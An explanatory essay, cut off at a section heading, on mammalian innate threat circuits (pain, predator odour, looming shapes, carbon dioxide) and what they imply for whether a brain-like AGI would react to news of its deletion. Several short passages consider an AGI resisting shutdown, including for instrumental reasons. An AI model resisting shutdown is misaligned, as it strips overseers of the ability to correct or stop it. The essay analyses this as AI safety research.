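# Innate threat and self-preservation circuits in a brain-like AGI, and what would set them off

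## Hardwired alarms, learned concepts and the question of shutdown

Mammals are born with circuits that detect particular physical signals of danger and trigger a fixed response. Damaged tissue makes an animal pull away. A mouse runs for its nest or freezes when it sees a dark shape growing overhead, even the first time. An innate alarm is a detector like this together with the responses wired to it.

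Suppose that a machine whose learning and motivation work on the same principles as a brain's reads a message saying that its operators will delete it tonight. Would it recoil, as the mouse does from the dark shape? The mouse's alarm needs no understanding, but the machine could treat the message as a threat only after understanding it, because a string of characters has nothing physically in common with a wound or a shadow. Nobody has yet built such a machine, so any answer is an inference from neuroscience, learning theory and simpler artificial agents.

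### Brain-like AGI and its rewards

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do everything human intelligence can do. In *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"* (2026), Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, considers a brain-like AGI, which would use principles of learning and cognition similar to the human brain's. It could run on ordinary chips and would not need to copy the brain's instincts. It would differ considerably from today's large language models, which acquire most of their abilities by imitating text. The neuroscientist Adam Marblestone writes in the magazine Asterisk that if those models turn out to be enough to reach AGI, studying the brain may contribute little to AI safety.

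Byrnes holds that the brain runs a form of model-based reinforcement learning that no programmer has yet reproduced. Reinforcement learning is learning from reward and punishment, as when a child touches a hot stove and does not do it again. The model is a set of learned expectations, such as that jumping into a lake makes one wet. An agent with both can foresee that a plan would lead to touching the stove and drop the plan before acting.

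In software, rewards come from the reward function, code that scores what happens as good or bad. The learning algorithm adjusts itself to raise the score. The same algorithm can learn to play chess or Go, depending on the rewards and data it receives. Byrnes notes that if the reward function always returned zero, the game-playing program MuZero would emit random outputs forever.

An animal's reward function makes pain bad and makes food good when the animal is hungry. Each built-in component of the function is an innate drive, or primary reward, which makes something attractive or aversive in itself. A wish to get out of debt, by contrast, is an explicit goal that grows out of innate drives combined with a lot of learned knowledge about money. Future programmers would have a slot in their code for the reward function, and they could fill it with copies of mammalian drives or with something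 no animal has ever had.

### Two subsystems

In *Two subsystems* (revised 2026), Byrnes divides the brain by whether its parts learn from scratch. Those that do form the Learning Subsystem, which includes the cortex, hippocampus, striatum, amygdala, cerebellum and a few smaller regions, and makes up more than 90 per cent of the human brain by volume. At first, the output of these parts helps the animal no more than random output would, but it gradually becomes useful with experience. An older figure of 96 per cent still circulates, for instance in *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024), a survey of what neuroscience might offer AI safety. Byrnes lowered it after removing the thalamus and the pallidum, two structures deep in the brain, from the Learning Subsystem.

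As Byrnes explains in *“Learning from scratch” in the brain* (revised 2026), learning from scratch does not mean a blank slate, because the genes still fix the learning rules, the large-scale wiring and settings such as how fast each region learns. On this view, they do not fix what is learned.

The Steering Subsystem is the remaining tenth or less of the brain, chiefly the hypothalamus and the brainstem, and the genome builds it largely in working order. Byrnes compares it to the part of a tax program that specifies which form goes with which state. When the body is cold, its circuits raise goosebumps. When the body is underfed, they produce hunger, reward the cortex for getting food, and reduce fertility, growth and sensitivity to pain. Such circuits can change a little with experience. One circuit in the mouse hypothalamus makes a mouse more aggressive the more fights it has won, but it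 works more like a counter than a store of knowledge.

The Steering Subsystem sends the Learning Subsystem rewards and error signals that shape what it learns. In Byrnes's admittedly oversimplified example, a squirrel's brainstem rewards burying nuts and a human's rewards high social status, so two broadly similar cortices end up doing very different things. The Learning Subsystem sends back forecasts from learned predictors, which are circuits trained to predict an innate response from the current thought or perception. The Steering Subsystem can also act without the Learning Subsystem, which makes sense where a single mistake is fatal. Byrnes's standard example is a mouse fleeing from a bird.

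### Why each subsystem needs its own eyes

Both subsystems process visual signals, the Learning Subsystem in the visual cortex and the Steering Subsystem in the superior colliculus, a structure in the midbrain. Taste and smell are similarly duplicated. Byrnes thinks this duplication is necessary and would build it into a machine, whereas the neuroscientist David Linden saw it as a sign of evolution's clumsiness.

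The argument is that the genome cannot connect a detector of expanding dark blobs in the visual cortex to a circuit for running away, because the visual cortex learns its patterns during the animal's life. Some of its neurons may come to represent expanding dark blobs, but the genes cannot specify in advance which ones, if any. The superior colliculus can serve as the detector because the genes do specify its layout. The cortex is useful for learning patterns too specific for evolution to have anticipated, such as the smell of an individual tree.

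Experiments support a role for the superior colliculus in innate defensive behaviour. *The neural circuits of innate fear*, a review, describes studies in which stimulating it produced defensive behaviour and damaging it impaired that behaviour. Shang, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Divergent midbrain circuits orchestrate escape and freezing responses to looming stimuli*, traced escape and freezing to two groups of the same class of neurons there, each with its own onward pathway. These findings don't rule out some influence from the cortex, though the fastest responses leave little time for it.

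The same reasoning applies to the message about deletion. If the machine has a concept of deletion, it is in the learned part, at a location that no one could have written into the hardwired part beforehand. Marblestone illustrates the difficulty with the shame of making a mistake in front of an admired scientist. The Steering Subsystem contains no representation of a scientist, yet on Byrnes's theory much of the unpleasant feeling originates there. The question of how hardwired circuits can respond to learned concepts is a version of what the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad named the symbol grounding problem. People do feel shame, so if the theory is right, something must connect the learned concepts to the hardwired circuits. Byrnes proposes that the learned predictors do this.

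### The cue and the danger

A hardwired detector responds to a cue (a physical signal), not to the danger that the cue usually indicates. In the wild the two mostly occur together, so the difference is easy to miss. Yilmaz and Meister (2013) separated the two in *Rapid Innate Defensive Responses of Mice to Looming Visual Stimuli*. They put mice one at a time in a box with a monitor for a ceiling and a nest in one corner. After ten minutes of plain grey, a black disc appeared overhead, grew from 2 to 20 degrees of the mouse's visual field in a quarter of a second, and repeated this fifteen times. Although no bird was present, most of the mice ran for the nest and the others froze. Three of the ten set off before the first disc had reached full size.

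Fairly small changes to the image kept the alarm from going off. Mice did not flee within a second from a white expanding disc, a disc that darkened without growing or a bright disc that shrank, although some retreated later. Discs that expanded at a tenth of the most effective rate had no effect, and a black disc shown below the floor caused no escapes. In *Visual spatial location influences selection of instinctive behaviours in mouse* (2023), mice fled from an overhead disc in 75 per cent of trials and from one at the side in 53 per cent, and they fled more slowly from the one at the side. An alarm built like this can go off when there is no danger, and it can presumably miss a real threat that has the wrong shape, colour or speed.

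A mouse does not have to learn an innate defensive response from an encounter with a predator, but experience can still change that response. Narushima, Agetsuma and Nabekura (2022), in *Development and experience-dependent modulation of the defensive behaviors of mice*, found that the probability of escape rose from about 18 per cent at three weeks of age to about 66 per cent at four. Other mice, kept in darkness for that week, escaped 22 per cent of the time, compared with 54 per cent for mice housed in identical boxes with the lights on. The mice kept in darkness also froze far more often, so their alarm still worked but tended to produce a different response.

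### The alarm and the feeling

Joseph LeDoux, a neuroscientist who spent much of his career mapping how rats learn to respond to threats, now advises against describing the mouse as afraid. *As soon as there was life, there was danger* (LeDoux, 2022) separates the defensive survival circuit, which detects a threat and organises behaviour and bodily changes, from fear, the conscious state. He argues that a threat triggers both by separate routes, one through the amygdala to behaviour and physiology, and the other through cortical circuits that assemble the feeling. Part of the evidence comes from studies of people who saw threatening images too briefly to notice them. Their amygdalas and bodies responded, but they reported no fear. People with amygdala damage can also still have emotional experiences under some conditions.

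Jaak Panksepp, a founder of affective neuroscience, disagreed, arguing that basic emotions are felt at the subcortical level, below the cortex. *Affect before diagnosis* (2026), which works in that tradition, grants that no experiment can demonstrate this. It also points out that both camps accept that subcortical circuits drive defensive behaviour, but they disagree about consciousness. Their agreement about behaviour is enough for the question about machines, because saying that an alarm would fire in a brain-like AGI means that a detector would trigger its responses. The claim leaves open whether the machine would feel anything.

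LeDoux's and Byrnes's terms do not match exactly. LeDoux's survival circuits run through the amygdala, which Byrnes counts as part of the Learning Subsystem, and they can respond to triggers that the animal has learned. Here, "innate alarm" means only the hardwired detector and its hardwired responses.

### How well the division stands up

Byrnes's scheme is a hypothesis, and it resembles an older theory whose account of evolution was wrong. From the 1960s, Paul MacLean promoted the triune brain, a reptilian core wrapped in an emotional limbic system and topped by a rational neocortex. *The Brain Is Adaptive Not Triune* reproduces a passage in which MacLean likened the three to interconnected biological computers, each with its own intelligence and memory. *Art therapy and neuroscience* (2024) explains that reptiles have counterparts of the supposedly newer layers, though these differ from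 those of mammals in size and proportion.

Byrnes admits that the Steering Subsystem looks suspiciously like MacLean's reptilian brain, but replies that he divides brain parts by whether they learn from scratch, not by their evolutionary age. The earliest vertebrates, half a billion years ago, already had a simple learning part and a simple steering part. Even fruit flies send smell signals both to a structure that seems to learn from scratch and to another that does not. This answers the objection that his division relies on MacLean's bad evolutionary history, but it does not show that the line between learned and hardwired falls where Byrnes draws it.

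Many researchers would draw the line between hardwired and learned elsewhere. Evolutionary psychologists such as Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker think that the cortex contains evolved modules, and others think of it as a network that evolution has already partly trained. A neuroscientist commenting on Byrnes's essay objected that neurons in the visual cortex already responded selectively to the orientation of edges in animals whose eyelids experimenters had kept shut. Byrnes allows for some learning before birth, perhaps from waves of spontaneous activity in the retina, which might explain such a result, but the question is open. It has limited relevance to shutdown, because a cortex that starts with edge detectors is still very far from one that starts with a concept of deletion. If whole concepts were prewired, as a strong modular view might hold, the genes could attach an alarm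 to them directly and the addressing problem would shrink.

Marblestone, who is sympathetic to the theory, calls it "far from validated in its details" but lists evidence for it. A 2023 study by Fei Chen and colleagues found that the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem hold a disproportionate number of the mouse brain's distinct cell types, as expected if evolution put its most detailed instructions there. Other laboratories have located circuits in the mouse hypothalamus that govern mating and the drive to seek company after isolation. In songbirds, dopamine neurons signal whether a note has moved closer to the tutor's song or further from it. Flies have about twenty kinds of dopamine neuron, which feed separate compartments of their learning centre. Together, these findings make it fairly believable that the brain has an elaborate, hardwired source of many different teaching signals.

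The learned predictors have less support. Byrnes has not fully worked out where they sit in the brain or how they combine with innate circuits to produce a particular social instinct, and Marblestone expects that testing the proposals would take very large brain-mapping projects. This is a problem for the deletion message case, because in the theory the predictors would have to connect a sentence to an alarm.

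### Shutdown, pause and deletion

When an animal dies, its body stops, its brain decays, and nobody can start it again. A machine can stop without losing what it has learned or the possibility of running again. Shutdown ends its operation. A pause does too, but the machine later resumes from a saved state, which stores everything it has learned. Deletion destroys that saved state. After a shutdown, operators might delete the system's files a minute later, or keep them for years without deciding whether to run it again. The machine might learn of any of these events in advance, as in the case of the message, or undergo them with no warning.

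A machine with a goal it could reach only while running would have a reason to resist shutdown, even if it had no fear or drive to survive. Because of this instrumental self-preservation, resistance to shutdown would not prove that an alarm had fired.

How a brain-like AGI would react to the message therefore depends on what mammalian alarms detect and whether anything in a shutdown or deletion resembles it. It also depends on how far learning can extend an alarm from its innate cue to a sentence about the future. Finally, it depends on which alarms the designers include, since they choose the machine's reward function.

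## The alarms for pain, predators and approaching objects

Pain, the smell of a cat and a dark shape overhead reach a mouse's brain through different senses, but the responses to all three depend on the periaqueductal grey (PAG), a sleeve of cells around a narrow fluid-filled channel in the midbrain. *The neural circuits of innate fear* describes an early experiment in which stimulating the amygdala or the hypothalamus made animals defend themselves, but not if the experimenters had destroyed the PAG. Stimulating the PAG still made animals defend themselves after the experimenters had destroyed the amygdala and the hypothalamus.

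The same review divides an alarm into three stages. Sense organs and their first relays detect the threat, a middle stage combines their signals with information about the surroundings, and an output stage, mainly the PAG, starts the response. Most of the evidence comes from rats and mice.

### Pain and damage

The pain alarm starts with nociceptors, nerve endings that respond to strong heat, strong pressure or chemicals from injured tissue. Their fibres run to the spinal cord, which can trigger a reflex that pulls a limb away before the brain is involved. Cells in the spinal cord also send the signal up to the parabrachial nucleus, a relay in the brainstem. From there it goes to the central amygdala, which drives the lower outer part of the PAG. Other fibres run from the spinal cord straight to the PAG.

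*Brain sites involved in endogenous analgesia* (Henderson, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) explains that the response depends on which part of the PAG the signal reaches. Brief pain in the skin activates a column of cells at the side. Stimulating this column makes a rat face its attacker or run, and raises its heart rate and blood pressure. Pain in muscles and internal organs activates the column below. Stimulating that column makes the rat still and unresponsive, and lowers its heart rate and blood pressure. Prolonged skin pain also activates the lower column, so the response probably depends on whether the animal can escape the pain rather than on which tissue hurts.

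Henderson and colleagues found a similar division in 25 people, using a scanner powerful enough to separate the columns. Brief heat on the skin activated the side column, and an injection of salt solution into a forearm muscle activated the lower one. The bodily changes in people match the rat's less well, since painful injections under the skin and into muscle both raised heart rate and blood pressure in another experiment.

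A rat given an electric shock through the floor jumps and squeals, then freezes. *The role of learning in threat imminence and defensive behaviors* (Fanselow, 2018) argues that the rat freezes because it has just learned to associate the box with the shock. Researchers had for many years taken the freezing to be an innate response to pain, but a rat shocked the moment it enters a new box does not freeze. It has to spend some time in the box first. On this account, the innate response to a shock is brief, and most of the defensive behaviour that follows is learned.

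A person can also detect damage without minding it. People with pain asymbolia can feel a pinprick and recognise it as painful, but they don't pull away, and some smile. Some also fail to react when another person makes a threatening gesture. Their nociceptors still work, but the signal is no longer aversive. This rare condition usually follows damage to the insula, a fold of cortex on each side of the brain. There are few patients, and their injuries often extend beyond the insula, so the condition does not show exactly where aversion arises.

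Pain asymbolia is hard to fit into Byrnes's scheme because it can follow injury to the insula, which is part of the cortex and so belongs to the Learning Subsystem. Either aversion depends partly on learned circuits, or the injury cuts a connection between them and the hardwired ones. In either case, a machine could have damage sensors without a pain alarm. It would find a cracked joint aversive only if its designers connected the sensor that detects the crack to the reward function or to a built-in response.

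The pain alarm can go off when nothing is damaged. Capsaicin, the hot ingredient in chilli peppers, activates the same receptor as scalding heat. The alarm can also fail to go off when damage is severe. Brain tissue has no nociceptors, so surgeons can cut it in an awake patient without causing pain. People born unable to feel pain can injure themselves without noticing.

The brain can also turn the pain alarm down. Signals from the PAG pass through the lower brainstem to the spinal cord, where they weaken incoming pain signals. Henderson and colleagues think this lets an animal keep running or fighting without being interrupted by less urgent pain. As a result, the pain alarm may be least sensitive when injury is most likely.

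### Predators and rivals

Rats and mice detect many predators by smell. Laboratory rats that have never met a cat freeze when they smell one, or stretch cautiously towards the source. *Olfactory instruction for fear* (Canteras, Pavesi and Carobrez, 2015) traces the pathway. Cat fur odour activates the vomeronasal organ, a second smell organ at the base of the nose. A compound in carnivore urine activates receptors in the main lining of the nose, and one from the stoat's scent gland activates a third organ.

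All three signals converge on one part of the medial amygdala and then on the upper inner part of the ventromedial hypothalamus. That region and two neighbouring ones form a predator circuit, whose main output goes to the upper part of the PAG. The signal from at least one predator odour, a compound in fox faeces, takes a different route.

Canteras and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers used light to activate neurons in the ventromedial hypothalamus, the middle stage of this alarm, in mice. If the cage contained a hiding box, the mice went inside and stayed there while the stimulation continued. Without a box, they froze or ran and jumped, depending on the strength of the stimulation. So the hardwired part of the brain, perhaps with help from learned parts, can fit the response to the surroundings.

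Because the cue is an odour, the alarm can go off when no cat is in the room. The response to the odour alone is weaker than the response to a live cat, and consists mostly of cautious investigation. If the wind carries a predator's scent away from the animal, the predator would presumably not trigger this part of the alarm, though the animal might still see or hear it.

Mice use a different part of the hypothalamus to defend themselves against other mice than against predators. *Independent hypothalamic circuits for social and predator fear* (Silva, Mattucci and colleagues, 2013) reports that independent groups of neurons in the ventromedial hypothalamus handle the two threats. The behaviour alone would have suggested a single fear circuit, because according to Medical News Today the mice ran away or froze whether the researchers exposed them to an aggressive mouse, a rat or a mild shock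 to the feet.

Bianca Silva's doctoral thesis, also titled *Independent hypothalamic circuits for social and predator fear*, gives more detail. A corridor joined each mouse's home cage to the box with the threat, so that the mouse could approach, investigate and flee. The team then used a drug to silence selected neurons in the ventromedial hypothalamus. Silencing the upper inner part impaired defence against the rat, and silencing the lower outer part impaired defence against the aggressive mouse. Silencing the region did not impair fear of the shock. The two circuits were no longer separable at the PAG.

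These experiments are evidence against the idea that the brain has a single innate detector for danger in general, which a new kind of threat could set off. However, the circuits are not completely separate. *The neural circuits of innate fear* cites a later study in which impairing the predator region also reduced fear of a tone that the mice had learned to associate with shock. The region for defence against other mice also takes part in mating and aggression, and stimulating it can make a male mouse attack a female or an inanimate object.

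*Human threat circuits* (Bertram, Hoffmann Ayala and colleagues, 2023) looked for a similar separation in people. The researchers recruited 45 healthy women and analysed brain scans from 40. The three threats were a painful shock to the wrist, a film clip of a bear leaping at the viewer and a clip of a man approaching with a knife. The researchers used each woman's earlier ratings of a range of shocks to choose a strength she would rate at about 8 out of 10. Each threat had its own run of 88 trials, in which the women saw simple shapes and predicted whether the threat would follow. The threat followed two of the shapes half of the time and never followed a third.

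The researchers compared brain activity while the women looked at the shapes, to avoid comparing the sensation of a shock directly with that of a film. In the amygdala, activity differed between all three pairs of threats. In the left hypothalamus, expecting the shock or the bear produced more activity than expecting the man, but activity did not differ significantly between the shock and the bear. The PAG responded to the expectation of a threat, with no detectable difference between the three.

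These results fit the idea that people also have partly separate circuits. But a horror film clip is a weak substitute for a real predator, the women found the shocks more arousing than the clips, and the scanner could not resolve individual nuclei. The original rodent model had also not predicted the response to shock in the hypothalamus. Because the shapes were learned signals, the study measured the expectation of a threat rather than an innate response to its cue. Silencing neurons in mice provides stronger evidence, because it shows that a response depends on a particular circuit.

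### Approaching objects

The alarm for approaching objects starts in the eye. *Dendritic and parallel processing of visual threats in the retina* identifies a type of cell in the mouse retina that responds strongly to an expanding shadow but not to related kinds of motion. These cells excite two types of output cell, which together send an approach signal to the superior colliculus.

*The neural circuits of innate fear* describes two routes from there. One runs through a small neighbouring brainstem nucleus and seems to produce escape with a faster heartbeat. The other runs through the thalamus to the amygdala and seems to produce freezing with a slower heartbeat. The visual cortex can also influence the superior colliculus. How the routes interact is still unclear.

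The quickest mice that Yilmaz and Meister tested with a growing disc overhead reacted faster than mice reportedly do to a painful shock.

*Visual spatial location influences selection of instinctive behaviours in mouse* compared this kind of disc with a small one that drifts across the screen, as a distant bird would. Ten mice saw a black disc grow from 1 to 25.5 centimetres across in a quarter of a second, five times in a row. Another ten saw a 2.5-centimetre disc cross the screen in 3.5 seconds. Some mice both froze and escaped in the same trial, so one trial can count towards both rates.

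| Display | Trials with escape | Trials with freezing |
|---|---|---|
| Growing disc, overhead | 75% | 11% |
| Growing disc, at the side | 53% | 46% |
| Drifting disc, overhead | 19% | 56% |
| Drifting disc, at the side | 5% | 49% |

When the small disc drifted past at the side, near the floor, the mice approached the screen in 80 per cent of trials, perhaps because the disc resembled an insect they could eat. Some of the "freezing" in that condition may therefore have been a pause to watch prey rather than a response to a threat.

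The rates also vary between groups of mice. Yilmaz and Meister moved their laboratory from Harvard to Caltech during the study. The Harvard mice always fled, but some of the Caltech mice froze. The researchers suspect that differences in housing affected the animals' internal state.

The disc's shape, colour and speed can cause mistakes, and movement elsewhere in the scene can suppress the alarm. When Yilmaz and Meister surrounded the disc with drifting stripes or checks, fewer mice fled within a second. A real hawk against a moving background might provoke a slower response than a black disc on a plain grey screen.

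### How near the threat is

Mice mostly freeze when a small disc drifts past, and mostly run when a disc grows rapidly. This fits Fanselow and Lester's 1988 theory that an animal's choice of defence depends on how close it is to being caught. *The ecology of human fear* (Mobbs, Hagan and colleagues, 2015) describes the theory's four stages. In its nest, the animal is safe. When it leaves to look for food, it becomes more vigilant because a predator could appear. When it detects a predator that has not yet attacked, it usually freezes. Once the predator attacks, the animal runs, jumps or fights.

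The stage depends on the type of predator and the likelihood of meeting one, as well as on physical distance. Fanselow notes that gazelles let hyenas come closer than cheetahs before fleeing. Rats that face danger at a feeding site change their meal pattern so that they are exposed less often but still get enough to eat.

A formula by the ecologists Lima and Dill, which Mobbs and colleagues discuss, shows why different stages call for different defences:

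P(death) = 1 − exp(−αdT)

Here α is the rate at which the animal meets predators, d is the probability that a meeting kills it, and T is the time it spends at risk. Suppose a mouse meets a predator once every ten hours on average, one meeting in five is fatal, and the mouse spends ten hours in the open. Then αdT is 0.1 × 0.2 × 10, or 0.2, and the mouse has about an 18 per cent chance of dying. Before a predator appears, the mouse can reduce α and T by changing when and where it eats. Once one has appeared, it can only reduce d, for instance by freezing so that the predator overlooks it or by running away.

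People show a similar shift as a threat approaches. Mobbs and colleagues describe experiments in which volunteers in a scanner tried to escape an artificial predator that could chase them through a maze and shock them if it caught them. While the predator was far away, activity was higher in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead. As it came closer, activity shifted to the PAG. Volunteers with more activity in the PAG pressed more wrong buttons and ran into the walls of the maze. In another experiment, activity in the PAG rose as a tarantula came closer to the volunteer's foot.

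In an animal, planning dominates while a threat is hours away, and fixed responses take over when it is close. If a brain-like AGI had alarms organised the same way, a message that it will be deleted in several hours might at most make it more vigilant, even if the message counted as a threat. This is an inference from findings on animals and people facing predators, and it assumes that the designers copied the whole arrangement.

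### What an alarm does besides making the animal run

Freezing and flight are fixed actions that the animal doesn't learn by trial and error. Fanselow's explanation is that an animal that tried ineffective defences on a predator would probably not survive to learn from its mistakes. Experience has little effect on the form of these actions, though it affects when the animal uses them. The equivalent in a machine would be a built-in routine that takes control from whatever plan the learned part was following.

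Alarms also seize attention. Animals stop what they are doing and turn towards the threat, and the looming disc made mice stop rearing up to explore. According to Mobbs and colleagues, the release of noradrenaline, a chemical messenger, broadens the search for danger but reduces concentration on a task. Above some level of alarm, they suggest, it may impair the prefrontal cortex, leaving behaviour under the control of more rigid midbrain responses. A machine with this feature would notice danger quickly but might reason badly while the alarm lasted.

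The body prepares at the same time. The heart speeds up or slows down depending on the response, and stress hormones rise more slowly. In rats, stimulating the part of the PAG that produces flight sends more blood to the hind legs, while stimulating the part that produces fighting sends more to the head and face. A machine's designers could similarly have an alarm release reserve power or shift computing time to urgent tasks.

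The most important output for a machine that learns is probably the teaching signal. Canteras and colleagues describe a study in which researchers injected a stimulating drug into the predator circuit of rats while the rats smelled amyl acetate, a normally neutral odour. The injection caused no obvious defensive behaviour, but two days later the odour alone made the rats behave defensively. Activity in the circuit had taught them to treat a harmless smell as a threat, even though no predator had been present.

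Another experiment did the reverse, and impaired the teaching but not the response. Researchers inactivated a part of the thalamus that carries signals from the predator circuit to the cortex, then exposed rats to a cat. The rats defended themselves normally, but later showed much less fear of the place where they had met the cat. A designer could in principle build an alarm that only triggers a response, or one that only teaches.

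### What people feel when surgeons stimulate these circuits

Surgeons sometimes implant electrodes deep in the brain to treat severe illness, and a few patients have described what stimulation of the threat circuits feels like. Bertram and colleagues summarise case reports from patients with severe depression, cluster headaches or obsessive-compulsive disorder. When the current reached the hypothalamus, the patients felt strong anxiety and panic, their blood pressure rose, and they became short of breath and breathed too fast. Silva cites a patient who had a panic attack during stimulation of the ventromedial hypothalamus, the region that contains the predator circuit in mice.

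Stimulating the upper part of the PAG had a similar effect in 12 patients with chronic pain, who felt intense panic. But Henderson and colleagues report that stimulating the lower part reduced blood pressure in people, and that stimulating the PAG can also relieve pain.

These patients panicked although nothing was threatening them, so activity in the circuit can cause the feeling without a sensory cue. Few patients have had such stimulation, and the current may have spread to neighbouring tissue. The reports also don't settle the dispute between LeDoux and Panksepp about where fear arises, because the hypothalamus and the PAG also send signals up to the cortex, which could have produced the feeling in response.

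The reports suggest that in a brain-like AGI, the later stages of an alarm would respond to any strong enough input, including input from circuits that had learned what a sentence about deletion meant.

### Snakes and spiders

Snakes and spiders are perhaps the best-known candidates for an innate human fear of a particular kind of object. People develop phobias of them far more often than of flowers. If genes could specify a fear of snakes, that would be some reason to think they could specify a fear of other complicated things.

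Fanselow thinks that animals do not recognise predators innately. He argues that encoding every predator in all its variations would be "a fantastic load on the genes", whereas an animal that learns quickly needs only a few innate signals to learn from. The usual evidence for innate recognition is that animals defend themselves the first time they meet a threat, but he rejects it. Rats freeze when they first see a cat, but not if they and the cat enter the chamber at the same moment, just as they do not freeze after a shock given as soon as they enter. They also defend themselves the first time a motorised Lego robot surges at them while they are foraging, and evolution cannot have prepared them for that. Fanselow concludes that they learn about the danger during the encounter.

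His argument works less well for simpler cues. A surging robot is also a fast-approaching object, so the looming alarm might explain part of the rats' reaction without any learning. Mice that start to run before the first disc has finished growing have had almost no time to learn about it. Silencing part of the hypothalamus also impairs defence against a rat but not fear of a shock, which would be surprising if rodents learned to fear predators only through the system that handles shock.

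The evidence for learning is stronger with snakes. Fanselow describes research by the psychologist Susan Mineka, who found that rhesus macaques born in the wild were intensely afraid of real and toy snakes, while those born in the laboratory were not. Young macaques quickly learned the fear by watching an adult react to a snake, even on video. When Mineka edited the video so that the adult seemed to be reacting to a flower, they learned little fear of flowers. The macaques therefore had to learn to fear snakes, but they did so much more readily than they learned to fear flowers.

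Two other findings complicate the account. In one study, squirrel monkeys born in a laboratory feared snakes if their early diet had included live insects, so they seem to have needed experience with small live animals but not with snakes. In *Mapping the neural circuitry of predator fear in the nonhuman primate*, Montardy, Kwan and colleagues (2020) studied six marmosets, small South American monkeys, from a breeding facility. When a canopy lifted to reveal a moving rubber snake, the marmosets fled and then spent 93 per cent of their time in the nest box, up from about 4 per cent.

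The researchers examined the brains of two marmosets after this test, and the active regions included the same parts of the hypothalamus and PAG as in rodents facing a predator. But the comparison object was a black box that did not move, and the researchers acknowledge that the marmosets may have fled from the sudden movement rather than the snake shape.

Human infants have had less opportunity to learn about snakes than adults. *Evolutionary Evidence*, part of an online textbook chapter on fear, describes an experiment by Thrasher and LoBue (2016) with infants aged six to nine months. The infants watched films of snakes or elephants while a frightened or happy voice spoke nonsense. When the screen unexpectedly turned white, the researchers measured how strongly and quickly the infants startled, along with changes in heart rate. People normally startle more strongly when they are already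 afraid, so infants with an innate fear of snakes should have startled most during the snake films, especially with the frightened voice.

When infants heard a frightened voice, they startled less strongly during films of snakes than during films of elephants. When they heard a happy voice, their startle did not differ between the animals. During the snake films, both the startle and the change in heart rate were smaller with the frightened voice than with the happy one, which suggests that the infants were paying attention rather than preparing to defend themselves. However, their startle peaked sooner during the snake films. Thrasher and LoBue concluded that infants detect snakes quickly without being afraid of them.

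The conclusion assumes that startle reflects fear in infants as it does in adults, and the experiment would have missed a fear that appears only later in development. Still, the conclusion agrees with the macaque experiments and with an earlier study in which young children quickly found a snake among other pictures. On present evidence, an innate tendency to notice snakes and learn to fear them is more likely than an innate fear of them. The infant experiment did not include spiders, and the frequency of spider phobias does not show whether fear of spiders is innate, since a bias in attention or learning could explain it just as well.

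## The suffocation alarm, which detects carbon dioxide and not death

The suffocation alarm depends on proteins that respond to acid, which genes can specify even though they may be unable to specify what a snake looks like. A person who cannot breathe dies from lack of oxygen, but most of the distress comes from carbon dioxide, the waste gas that the lungs normally remove. The two problems usually occur together because a blocked airway keeps oxygen out and carbon dioxide in. But people can panic in a safe laboratory if carbon dioxide rises while they still have enough oxygen, and they can get no warning in a room with too little oxygen to keep them alive if carbon dioxide doesn't build up.

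### From carbon dioxide to air hunger

The body's cells produce carbon dioxide all the time. If a person breathes too little, or breathes air that already contains a lot of the gas, it builds up in the blood. There it reacts with water to form carbonic acid, which releases hydrogen ions:

CO₂ + H₂O ⇌ H₂CO₃ ⇌ H⁺ + HCO₃⁻

A standard formula gives the acidity of the blood:

pH = 6.1 + log₁₀([HCO₃⁻] ÷ (0.03 × PCO₂))

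Here [HCO₃⁻] is the bicarbonate concentration in millimoles per litre, and PCO₂ is the carbon dioxide pressure in millimetres of mercury. Typical values of 24 and 40 give a pH of 7.4. If the pressure doubled and the bicarbonate stayed the same, the pH would fall to 7.1, which is more acidic. Carbon dioxide also passes easily from the blood into the brain, where it lowers the pH too. A brain emulated in software would have no blood to acidify, so its suffocation alarm would depend on the input its programmers gave the simulated sensors.

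Several sensors in the body detect the change. Some are in the carotid and aortic bodies, small organs beside the large arteries of the neck and chest. Others are in the brainstem, mainly in a cluster of cells called the retrotrapezoid nucleus. The sensors affect breathing first. Améndola and Weary (2020), in *Understanding rat emotional responses to CO2*, report that people who inhale air with 5 to 7 per cent carbon dioxide breathe faster and more deeply, which helps clear the excess. If that is not enough, they may feel air hunger, an unpleasant sense of needing more air than they are getting.

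It generally takes more carbon dioxide to trigger fear and escape than to trigger heavier breathing. Kinkead, Ambrozio-Marques and colleagues (2023), in *Estrogens, age, and, neonatal stress*, point out that escape is a useful second response because leaving a space full of stale air works better than breathing harder in it. They estimate that the acid-sensitive neurons in the amygdala are about ten times less sensitive than those in the retrotrapezoid nucleus, although nobody has compared the two directly.

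### An acid sensor in the mouse amygdala

Ziemann, Allen and colleagues (2009), in *The Amygdala Is a Chemosensor that Detects Carbon Dioxide and Acidosis*, looked for the sensor that triggers fear in response to carbon dioxide. They suspected ASIC1a, a channel in neurons' membranes that opens when the surrounding fluid becomes acidic. Normal mice froze when they breathed 10 per cent carbon dioxide, but mice lacking the gene for the channel froze much less. The researchers also let mice move for ten minutes between a chamber with 15 per cent carbon dioxide and one with less than 2 per cent. Normal mice spent more than 90 per cent of the time in the fresher air, while mice without the channel spent similar amounts of time in each chamber. Both groups breathed harder in response to the gas, so the breathing reflex must use a different sensor.

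The researchers injected slightly acidic fluid into the amygdala to find out where the channel mattered. Normal mice froze, although they had plenty of air and had not inhaled any extra carbon dioxide, so acid in the amygdala can set off the alarm by itself. Injections that missed the amygdala had much less effect. The researchers then used a virus to restore the channel in the amygdalas of mice that lacked it, and those mice froze when exposed to carbon dioxide.

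ASIC1a is not a dedicated suffocation detector, since mice without it also respond less to predator odour and to places where they have received shocks. In *Microglial Acid Sensing Regulates Carbon Dioxide-Evoked Fear*, Vollmer, Ghosal and colleagues (2016) identified a second acid sensor involved in the fear of carbon dioxide, in microglia, the brain's immune cells. Some neurons in the hypothalamus also fire more in acidic fluid. *Acid-sensing ion channels in pain and psychiatric disorders*, a review, notes that carbon dioxide also acidified fluid elsewhere in the brain, so other regions may have contributed to the fear.

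Carbon dioxide made the mice freeze, but it did not teach them to fear the place where they had breathed it. When Ziemann and colleagues returned them to the box a day later, with ordinary air, the mice did not freeze. The gas did strengthen the memory of shocks received in the box. Mice shocked while breathing carbon dioxide froze more the next day than mice shocked while breathing air. By contrast, activating the predator circuit with a drug made rats fear a harmless smell.

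### Fear that rises with the dose

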